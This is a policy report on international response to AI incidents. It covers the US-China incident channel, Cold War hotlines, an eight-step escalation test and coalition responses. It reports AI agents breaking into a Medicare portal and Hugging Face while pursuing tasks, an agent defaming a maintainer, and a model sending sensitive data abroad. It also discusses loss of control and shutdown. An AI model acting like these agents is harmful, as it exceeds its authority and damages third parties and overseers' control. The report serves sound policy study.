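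States that belong to no common group can use the UN's Global Points of Contact Directory, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state nominates a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps the list. More than 100 states have joined. A government that traces an attack to a server abroad can look up the contact there, ask for help and say whether it suspects that state of involvement. In the earlier example of the Kenyan hospitals, officials could use the directory to find their counterparts in Finland, Canada and Argentina, if all of the countries had nominated someone.

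The UN office checks the directory with "ping" tests, in which it asks each contact to confirm receipt of a short message. A prompt reply shows that somebody reads the inbox, but it is little evidence that they could reach a minister at night, order a search of a company's logs or even share what their own office already knows. Simulated incidents are a better test because contacts have to make requests and decide how much to reveal. Participation is voluntary, and a state that ignores a real request faces no penalty.

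Private companies can't use the directory to warn governments. If OpenAI had sent its Medicare warning directly to Australia's national cyber team, the team would have received it most of a week sooner, but OpenAI's own delay would have been just as long.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, probably have the greatest need for a reliable way to warn each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system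 for AI safety*.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet gives no further details about the channel. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account uses "AI incidents" instead, The Straits Times reported, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

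The sentence doesn't describe the incidents that would justify a message or what one side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also gives no starting date for the channel, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The channel is separate from the new US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, for which the fact sheet did promise another exchange by November.

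The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications could overlap with the AI safety channel. If a stray AI agent entered a military network, officials would have to decide which channel to use, and neither government has said publicly how they would choose.

A week after the summit, Bessent still described the procedure as something he planned to propose. Bessent told Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that he thought Beijing would agree to a notification process. The presidents had probably agreed in September that a channel should exist and left their officials to decide how it would work. Bessent said the talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological threats,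 which are the incidents an international response would have to deal with.

Bessent also suggested that China became interested because a series of developments made its officials realise how powerful the country's open models were. One of these, he said, was an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is one negotiator's account of the other side's motives, so it deserves some caution. If he is right, though, the channel will have a particular problem with open-weight models, because Beijing can't pass on a warning that no Chinese company can give.

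Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, though he did not define "serious". He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The aim, he said, was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

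Outside experts have suggested thresholds that would produce very different channels. Paul Triolo suggested the lowest, which is unauthorised access by an AI agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would not have met that threshold. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that both leaders should quickly hear about a case affecting nuclear command systems or something equally critical.

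Under Triolo's threshold, governments would learn of incidents earlier, but the warnings might overwhelm the channel, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to notify. Chan's would keep the channel free for emergencies, but governments would not warn each other during the weeks when an intrusion is still harmless and easy to stop. A sensible compromise would be to have technical staff exchange small cases routinely and reserve the political channel for cases like Sisson's. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff either way, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

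#### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The timing was awkward because Washington had just tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, and the head of Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm, hour-long meeting.

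The meeting produced little in writing about the channel. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* went to press. Trump told reporters that he and Xi thought safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were positive. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

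Bessent later told the American broadcaster CNBC about a different result, an agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the military understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

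None of these accounts of Shenzhen reports that the incident channel had opened, or names the officials at either end. The same presidents agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and officials from both countries held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reports that a working group on agriculture was to follow. The board shows that the two governments can set up a working body within half a year when they want to, although it had a four-month head start on the incident channel and tariffs are easier to discuss than AI.

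The leaders' next opportunity to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### What earlier hotlines suggest

Sceptics can fairly call the US-China channel symbolic so far. Nobody outside the two governments knows when an official would have to use it, who would answer or what that person would have to do. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked "who sits at each end". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted whether the two governments would use the channel effectively, though he thought it was an easily achievable confidence-building measure.

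Supporters of a direct line between governments argue that they can work out the rules once the line exists. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that a notification mechanism requires only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable, not strategic trust. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking before they need one. Sisson similarly thinks that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation.

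During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and it was working by the end of August. The link was a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone line, because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding.

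The memorandum provided for the link's use "in time of emergency" but didn't define an emergency. On that point it was as vague as the sentence of September 2026. It did specify almost everything else, including the route of the cable, a radio backup, the machines, the encryption and who would pay for what. Each government also agreed to deliver messages promptly to its own head of government. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so both sides knew that the equipment worked and that someone was on duty.

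American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a major crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Christopher LaRoche fears that Washington or Beijing would struggle to send a similar message about a stray AI agent.

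In 1971, eight years after setting up the first line, the two governments defined a trigger for warnings. They agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent staffed offices that exchange routine notifications about missile launches and other matters. These agreements grew out of broader arms control talks, so use of the line was not their only cause. But the history does show that a line can be useful without a defined trigger, provided that it physically works and somebody has to answer it.

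China's record with the United States is less encouraging. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

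A clearer definition would not have helped in 2023, when both sides knew which incident the call was about. The Chinese government chose not to answer because it was angry, and a crisis line matters most when one side is angry. Rules can lapse as well. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a process for handling requests for help with cybercrime, with points of contact, ministerial reviews twice a year and a hotline for disputes. The process fell out of regular use within a few years as relations worsened.

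These cases support the reply's claim that a line can start without a definition of an incident. They also support the sceptics, because a line can't do much without named people who have standing orders to answer it. Those orders would be easier to follow if the first contact were between technical staff, because a duty officer who acknowledges a log file concedes much less than a defence minister who takes a call. Regular test messages and minor notifications would also make answering in a crisis look routine. Neither measure needs an agreed definition, but a government determined to stay silent could still do so.

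A US-China hotline that exactly copied the Washington-Moscow line would still leave out AI developers. In 1963 both governments controlled the weapons they were worried about and could find out quickly whether one had gone astray. The US government doesn't run OpenAI's agents, and the company took eight days to notice that they had attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times identifies the private sector as a missing element of the US-China plan. Until developers have to report such incidents quickly to their own governments, US officials may have nothing to send over the line, or may have to answer questions from Beijing before anyone in Washington knows what happened.

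## Deciding when an incident needs an international response

A government can warn another with one message, but a joint response requires staff, money and political attention. Governments therefore need to agree on an escalation threshold before they have to apply it under pressure.

If the threshold is too low, false alarms wear out the people who answer them and eventually give them good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. Suppose governments screened 1,000 AI incidents a year, ten of which needed a joint response. A test that caught nine of those ten and wrongly flagged one in twenty of the others would produce about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false.

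If the threshold for an international response requires proof, help may come too late to contain the incident. By the time investigators can prove that someone used a stolen model to make a weapon, the thief may have copied the model many times and people may already be ill.

### The health test in Annex 2

Public health has had a written test since 2007. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, set out in the WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, is a one-page flowchart that national officials apply to events in their own territory. It treats events in three ways:

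- **Notify without asking the questions.** This applies to any case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).
- **Always ask the questions.** This applies to cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and diseases of special regional concern such as dengue.
- **Ask the questions if the event could be of international concern.** This covers everything else, including events with an unknown cause. Amendments from 2024, reproduced by the Council of the EU, specifically mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

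The four questions are:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

PAHO's *Risk assessment*, guidance from the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that a state must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, 11 lead to notification, which does not itself declare an emergency. Officials can stop as soon as they have two yes answers, so they don't have to settle the hardest question first. If they don't reach two, the flowchart calls for reassessment when they know more.

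None of the questions is about who or what caused the event. The test also covers chemical agents and contaminated food as well as infections, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. This flexibility makes the test vague, and two ministries could reasonably disagree about what counts as "serious" or "unusual".

### An eight-step test for AI incidents

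*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a comparable test for AI. The test has three possible outcomes: "escalate" mobilises other governments, "alert" shares information or offers help, and "discard" means no international action follows.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Go to 2, even if confidence is low | Discard if confidence is medium or high; if it is low, gather evidence first |
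| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Go to 3 | Discard |
| 3 | Has an immediate trigger occurred? | Escalate | Go to 4 |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a recent pattern? | Combine the incidents and go to 5a | Assess it alone and go to 5a |
| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category, such as injury, financial loss or loss of privacy? | Go to 5b | Go to 6 |
| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Go to 6 |
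| 6 | Does cross-border spread require international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Go to 7 |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? | Escalate | Go to 8 |
| 8 | Was there a near miss that could have been severe and could recur in other systems or countries? | Alert | Discard |

Step 3 works like the list of diseases that states must always report. Any one of three triggers is enough, even if nobody has yet been harmed: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's parameters without confirmed containment; or no confirmation that a developer can correct or shut down its system.

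Step 4 is to look for a shared cause. Incidents count together if they occur within about 30 days and share a technical cause, such as the same model. The period is 60 days for incidents with a similar pattern of use and 90 days for incidents with similar behaviour in different models.

Step 5b uses a five-level scale, on which level 4 is "severe" and level 5 is "catastrophic". Level 4 can apply to events far too small to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

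At step 6, assessors escalate any incident with confirmed harm in two or more countries. If harm is confirmed in fewer than two but is still spreading along a path that crosses borders, they escalate when containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issue an alert. If the harm has stopped spreading, they move on to step 7.

### How the test performed

Gomez and colleagues walked ten incidents through the steps, then varied the facts to see what would change the result.

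| Incident | Outcome | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Claude | Escalate | 5b |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | 6 |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | 6 |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | 5b |
| Russian disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate | 5b |
| Exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
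| AI agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer | Alert | 8 |
| Alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison | Discard | 1 |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1 |

The steps worked well for the espionage campaign because it was a distinct event with a clear role for AI, but they worked badly for harm that builds up across many small interactions. The paper scores the psychological harm at level 3 in one place and level 4 in another. The paper was written without a deadline, so a duty officer who has to score such harm quickly at night is unlikely to be more consistent.

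Another contradiction is that Step 2 excludes no field of use, yet the authors discarded the case of the targeting systems because it was military. They estimated that it was the most severe of the ten incidents, and suggested that such cases might need to be referred to another body.

For biological incidents, the ricin case is the most worrying. Step 1 is supposed to keep unclear cases under review, and nobody knew whether the suspects had used AI. The paper nevertheless discards the case, noting that the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. It then raises the possibility of adding a "hold for investigation" outcome to the test. This outcome is probably needed, since many biological cases would start with the same uncertainty.

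The time limits in step 4 also caused trouble, because investigators linked parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened and the test has no way to reopen an expired period. Step 6 also depends on whether the affected country can cope by itself, but no country has a standard assessment of its capacity to handle AI incidents. In health, by contrast, states report every year on 15 capacities for detecting and handling emergencies.

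The authors chose the incidents for these desk exercises and had no independently established correct answers to compare the results with. The exercises show where the instructions fail, but not whether officials from different governments would reach the same result, so the paper recommends exercises with policymakers and developers.

### The Medicare breach, step by step

The paper appeared two months before the Medicare breach, so its steps could not have been designed around that incident. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August 2026, so that date is the sensible starting point.

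**Steps 1 and 2** are easy because OpenAI's records showed that its agent had broken into the portal, and the test covers every type of system.

**Step 3** is less clear. The agent had not helped with a weapon or stolen a model, but assessors would have to decide whether OpenAI had been able to control it. The agent that defamed a software maintainer was not treated as out of control, because its developer could still intervene. By that standard, the Medicare case moves to step 4. A stricter assessor could object that OpenAI can't have had confirmed control of an agent whose break-in it missed for 54 days.

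The outcome depends largely on step 4. The Hugging Face break-in began 22 days after the Medicare breach, and in both cases OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems while pursuing a task. If the two incidents shared a cause, assessors would combine them. The combined incident would escalate at step 6 because it would have confirmed harm in both Australia and the United States. In August, only OpenAI had the records needed to establish whether the cause was the same.

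Assessed alone, the breach would have to be checked against later steps in the list. The known harm was too small for **step 5b**. **Step 6** would not apply because the harm was confined to Australia and apparently no longer spreading. Nobody had identified the lasting consequences abroad that **step 7** requires.

At Step 8, assessors would then ask whether the breach had nearly been severe. Anthropic had already disclosed similar breaches, so the problem could clearly recur elsewhere. But assessors would also need to know whether the agent could have reached patient records through the same flaw. Services Australia was best placed to check, and OpenAI had not yet told it about the breach. The answer would determine whether assessors issued an alert or discarded the incident, but to get it, someone would first have to give Services Australia the warning that the test was supposed to decide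 on.

The same breach could therefore end in any of the three outcomes. The paper accepts that a lack of information in the affected country can justify an alert, but none of its outcomes for step 6 depends on this. A simpler rule requiring developers always to tell the victim and its government about a break-in would have helped Australia more than all eight steps. Governments could then use the steps to decide whether anyone else needed to act.

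### An outbreak where AI help is only suspected

Suppose eight people in one city develop a severe pneumonia that doctors can't identify. Sequencing suggests someone altered the virus, and police hear that a suspect has been asking a chatbot about virology.

Under Annex 2, officials can quickly determine that the state must notify the WHO, because the event is serious and unusual. They don't need to mention the chatbot, and doctors don't need to wait for the police.

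The AI test may stall at step 1 if an official records "no, with low confidence", because the official must then resolve the uncertainty before continuing. The same facts could also support "yes, with low confidence", which lets the official continue while investigators look for evidence.

If the case continues to step 3, the official must say whether someone received expert-level help with a biological weapon. The form allows only yes or no, and nobody knows the answer. If the official treats "unknown" as "no" and moves on, the case will probably be escalated later because people have died or the virus is crossing borders. By then, investigators may have lost the chance to find other people who received the same help.

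Four facts are missing: whether the suspect asked an AI model for help, which model was used, what it produced, and whether anyone else made the same request. The suspect's devices may contain some of this information.

Finding the rest requires a request to developers that specifies the pathogen, approximate dates and, if possible, the suspect's account details. A suspicion should be enough to start that search. Treating patients and tracing their contacts should not depend on the results.

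### Who should apply the test

Developers usually have the earliest evidence of what a model did, but they have commercial and legal reasons to call an incident minor. They may also set their own threshold for reporting badly. Before the Canadian school shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not alert the police because it did not judge the danger credible and imminent enough, according to Gomez and colleagues. Heavy fines for failing to report could instead lead companies to report everything to avoid blame later.

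A developer's home state can demand records that a foreign government can't, but it may also want to protect an important company or conceal what its intelligence services know. A government is tempted to exaggerate if the suspected model comes from a rival country.

The **affected state** knows most about the harm and has the strongest reason to ask for help, but it may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or economic damage. The fourth question in Annex 2 makes this conflict explicit, because a government that answers yes is predicting restrictions on its own travellers or exports. A government could also overstate the role of AI to shift attention from its own poor security.

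An **international body** would have less at stake in any one incident and could compare reports from several developers. Such comparisons matter for step 4 because a single company can rarely see whether another company's models have behaved the same way. But the body would depend on others for evidence and might hesitate to offend the governments that fund it. It could also raise the alarm too often in an effort to prove its worth.

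Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before setting the triggers. On that basis, developers should report dangerous model behaviour, affected states should report harm, and a central body should look for connections. Any of them should be able to start an assessment that the others cannot block. The central body would need a legal right to ask for records, or developers and their governments could block an assessment by not replying.

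### Acting before AI involvement is certain

Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating an incident even without confirmed harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and its effects. All three may hold when a developer sees its model give weapons advice.

This argument applies when officials are uncertain about the harm. In a suspicious outbreak, they can see the harm but don't know whether AI contributed. Public health offers a precedent here too, since a state can notify the WHO before anyone has confirmed the cause.

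The economic case for caution goes back to 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping options open has value if a decision may cause irreversible damage and better information may arrive later. Gomez and colleagues apply this idea with a measure called *D*, the share of the damage that nobody can undo. It runs from 0, for complete recovery, to 1, for no recovery. Assessors estimate *D* separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the AI system, restoring the technology and repairing the effects on society. They use the worst value consistent with the first reports for the initial decision, and revise that value as evidence arrives.

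First reports rule out very little, so the worst plausible value will often be close to 1. A test that relied on that value alone would produce so many false alarms that people would stop trusting it. The paper acknowledges that escalating with low confidence could cause needless disruption and discredit the process.

Governments can reduce this problem by matching the action to the evidence. A credible suspicion would justify preserving logs, asking developers to search them and contacting technical staff abroad. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* similarly recommends that governments open a pre-established technical channel once a foreign connection seems plausible, before they publicly blame anyone. Suspending a widely used model would require stronger evidence, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it.

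Officials would have to agree on these levels in advance. Chatham House warns that improvising everything would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and a government is more likely to accept a disruptive request if it has already agreed what evidence would justify one. Each early request should also expire within days unless officials renew it with new evidence. A mistaken request to preserve logs would then take up some of a company's storage and a few hours of staff time.

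## Coalitions of willing states

When an incident needs an international response, a coalition of willing states is often the easiest arrangement to start, because only the states that take part have to agree to it.

A coalition response usually begins when the affected state asks for help, often through a letter or call to a government it already trusts. A state with suitable staff and transport offers to lead, and the two governments agree on which networks or buildings foreign responders can enter, what they may copy and when they will leave. Other states then pledge what they can spare, such as doctors, engineers, money or data about the attacker.

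The lead state coordinates the other members but doesn't command them. A French engineer on the team still takes orders from the French government. Each government may let a foreign coordinator set its people's daily tasks, but it can refuse a task or bring them home. The affected state keeps authority over its own territory and can end the team's visit.

In the earlier example of the Kenyan hospitals, Kenya might ask Canada to lead, since the AI agent's developer is Canadian. Canadian engineers could help restore the patient records while Canadian officials pressed the developer to close the attacker's account. Finland could pledge the server logs, and Argentina could look for the attacker. If the Finnish authorities took a week to produce the logs, Canada could ask them to hurry but could not compel them.

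### Cyber teams sent abroad in 2022

Albania, Montenegro and Costa Rica all received foreign help after severe cyberattacks in 2022. Most of the public dates are for announcements rather than requests or arrivals, so response times based on them are approximate.

Hackers working for the Iranian state attacked Albania's government on 15 July, destroying data and taking public services offline. Albania brought in Microsoft to lead the investigation. On 7 September the White House announced that American officials had been in the country "for weeks", so they probably arrived within five or six weeks of the attack. The FBI concluded that the hackers had been inside the network for about 14 months before they attacked.

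Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on the day of the White House announcement. Within days, a second attack disrupted the police systems that record border crossings, despite the visitors' help. A team from US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, also spent about three months searching Albanian networks for intruders.

US Cyber Command runs "hunt forward" operations, in which it sends a team abroad to search another country's networks for attackers. The host government must invite the team and chooses which networks it searches. The host gets expert help, and the Americans learn an attacker's methods before facing them on their own networks. Governments seldom publish the size of such teams, but the one that went to Ukraine shortly before the Russian invasion of 2022 grew to about 40 people.

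Montenegro announced a large attack on its government's servers on 26 August. The attackers had infected about 150 computers in ten public bodies. Montenegrin officials first blamed Russia, but a criminal ransomware group called Cuba claimed responsibility. Five days after the announcement, the interior ministry said FBI cyber specialists were on their way, and France sent a team from its national cybersecurity agency. This was a quick response, but the attack had begun some days before the announcement, and the FBI specialists had not yet arrived when the ministry spoke.

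In Costa Rica, the criminal group Conti attacked the finance ministry in mid-April 2022 and then other public bodies. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft all helped, partly by providing software and advice remotely, but the ministry's tax and customs platforms stayed down until June. On 31 May, another criminal group, Hive, attacked the public health service. The United States promised $25 million for Costa Rica's cyber defences in March 2023, almost a year after the first attack.

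When ransomware hit Costa Rica's state fuel company in November 2024, American specialists arrived within days. The State Department already had a programme for sending emergency help abroad, and the two governments had worked together for more than two years. This preparation is the most likely explanation for the quick response, though one case can't prove it.

In 2022, foreign teams arrived in time to repair and investigate, but too late to stop the first damage. They would have even less time to respond to an AI agent. In the first hours, containment depends on people who already have access to the affected network or the agent, usually staff of the victim and the developer.

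### Coalitions that stay together

Some governments have kept their coalitions going between attacks so that they don't have to form new ones each time. In December 2023 ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Estonia and Poland, formally launched the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber help for Ukraine. Ukraine lists its needs, and the members decide who will meet them. This reduces the risk that two donors buy the same equipment while nobody pays for something more urgent.

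Members of the Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates civilian cyber aid to Ukraine, had committed more than €200 million by the end of 2024. The mechanism started nearly two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, so it is poor evidence of how quickly a coalition could respond to a new emergency. It is better evidence that a coalition can sustain a long response without a treaty or common command, although each donor can still stop paying when its government changes or loses interest.

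The International Counter Ransomware Initiative is much larger and looser. The United States convened it in October 2021 with about 30 countries and the EU, and it had 68 members three years later. Members exchange information about ransomware groups. In 2023 they also agreed to help one another if ransomware hit a member's government or essential services, and many declared that their central governments should not pay ransoms. These are political promises that no court can enforce. The United States did not invite Russia, where many ransomware criminals live, to the first meeting.

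A smaller group of police forces took down Hive. The FBI got into Hive's network in late July 2022, about two months after the attack on Costa Rica's health service, and spent the next six months secretly collecting decryption keys. It gave keys to more than 300 victims while they were under attack and gave more than 1,000 keys to earlier victims. In January 2023 it seized the group's servers and websites with help from German and Dutch police.

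The Hive ransomware group had attacked more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries. The US Justice Department estimated that the decryption keys saved victims $130 million in ransoms. The police announced no arrests at the time. According to the FBI's director, only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported their attacks to law enforcement, so the FBI found most of them by watching the group.

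The police forces could work together without a joint commander because each used its own legal powers on its own territory. A similar group could deal with a criminal who runs AI agents on rented servers in several countries. But Hive continued to attack new victims during those six months of secrecy. American investigators made that trade-off for people in dozens of countries who didn't know about it.

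### Three lead states against Ebola

The response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,300 people, had the clearest division of labour between lead states. Guinea confirmed the disease in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) warned that the outbreak was out of control. On 9 September Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, wrote to Barack Obama asking for help, and a week later he announced a military mission.

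Britain took the lead in Sierra Leone and France in Guinea. This division followed historical ties rather than an assessment of who could do what best. Black American settlers had founded Liberia, Sierra Leone had been a British colony, and Guinea had been a French one.

| Lead state and country | Large-scale help announced | First treatment centre opened | Military personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Liberia | 16 September 2014 | About 10 November | About 2,800 at the peak |
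| Britain in Sierra Leone | 8 September 2014 | 5 November | 750 announced in October |
| France in Guinea | 18 September 2014 | Mid-November | Around 100, mostly medical staff, from January 2015 |

Each lead state took about eight weeks to get from its announcement to its first treatment centre. That is quick for building a hospital and training its staff, but it followed nearly six months in which no large government had taken charge of helping any of the three countries. Most of the delay came before Johnson Sirleaf wrote to Obama to request help, and he answered her letter within a week.

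The affected governments kept overall control. In Liberia, a health ministry official, Tolbert Nyenswah, ran the national response. American soldiers worked in support of the American aid agency, USAID, building treatment centres and training health workers but not treating patients. In Sierra Leone, the defence minister led a national response centre that British officers helped run. Charities staffed many of the foreign-built treatment centres, including Britain's first, which Save the Children managed.

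The eight-week delay had very different consequences in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Cases in Liberia had already peaked in September. The *New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 treatment units built by the American military had treated only 28 Ebola patients, and that nine had treated none. The soldiers' other work, such as training health workers, may have done more good.

In Sierra Leone, the epidemic was still growing when the beds arrived. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the beds added by Sierra Leone and its foreign partners had prevented about 57,000 cases by early February, and would have prevented roughly 12,500 more if they had arrived a month earlier. These figures are uncertain because they rely on a model of how the disease would have spread without the beds, but they show how much a few weeks can matter while cases are multiplying.

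The International Development Committee of Britain's House of Commons later criticised the government's aid department for relying too heavily on the WHO and reacting too slowly to MSF's warnings. In December 2014 MSF complained that the whole international response was slow and uneven. It argued that foreign governments were paying for buildings but leaving the staffing to local people and charities that had too little experience.

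Dividing the work by country also left gaps between the three efforts, because infected people crossed the borders. Nobody commanded all three missions, though the United Nations created an emergency mission in September to coordinate the wider response. Guinea, where the outbreak began, received the smallest military deployment. It was also the last of the three countries to be declared free of transmission for the first time, in December 2015, seven months after Liberia. France's smaller effort can't explain all of the delay, because many Guineans distrusted the response and some attacked health teams.

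### The Paris Call

Governments have not yet sent a coalition team to deal with an AI agent. The closest they have come is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, a promise to improve warnings. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 participants attended in person or by video.

The published lists of signatories do not match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research or civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI of Japan.

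Both lists date all the signatures to 9 November. According to the Canadian page, the list was still changing, so the three extra governments may have confirmed later that day. The Canadian text also omits "verification", which the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that urgently need results.

More governments have since joined. Macron later told a summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX, which did not name them.

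Scott Bessent attended for the United States, which did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Representatives of the United Nations and the OECD also attended, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

The text's commitment on warnings weakens when it reaches the practical steps. Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alerts essential, but in the practical steps they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. This covers cyber incidents, loss of control over an AI system and early signs of serious harm. Warnings could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

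The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", so they have not agreed to create one. The text names no office to receive a warning and no one to organise a joint response, and it sets no deadline for the study.

The developers made a firmer promise about containment. They committed to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, the stages at which several of the 2026 agent incidents occurred. But the companies decide whether to use them. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out that the agreement creates no international authority that could order a suspension and sets no sanctions or binding deadlines. The Lebanese news site Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), likewise found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's announcement.

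According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA argues that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The Medicare case suggests that CeSIA is right. OpenAI has now signed the Call, but the text sets no deadline or penalty that would apply if the company again took 29 days to warn a foreign government about a breach. Australia is on neither of the two published lists, and the text does not clearly entitle even signatories to a warning.

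Supporters can reply that the Call brings together companies and governments that would need each other in an emergency. Company signatures matter more than usual here because OpenAI and Anthropic can warn foreign governments whether or not Washington joins. In his message to the Barbados summit, Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to sell in signatories' markets. If enough governments adopted that rule, ignoring the voluntary declaration could become expensive for companies.

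### The network of AI institutes

The Paris signatories want to use an existing group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, bringing together government bodies that test advanced AI models or study their risks. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

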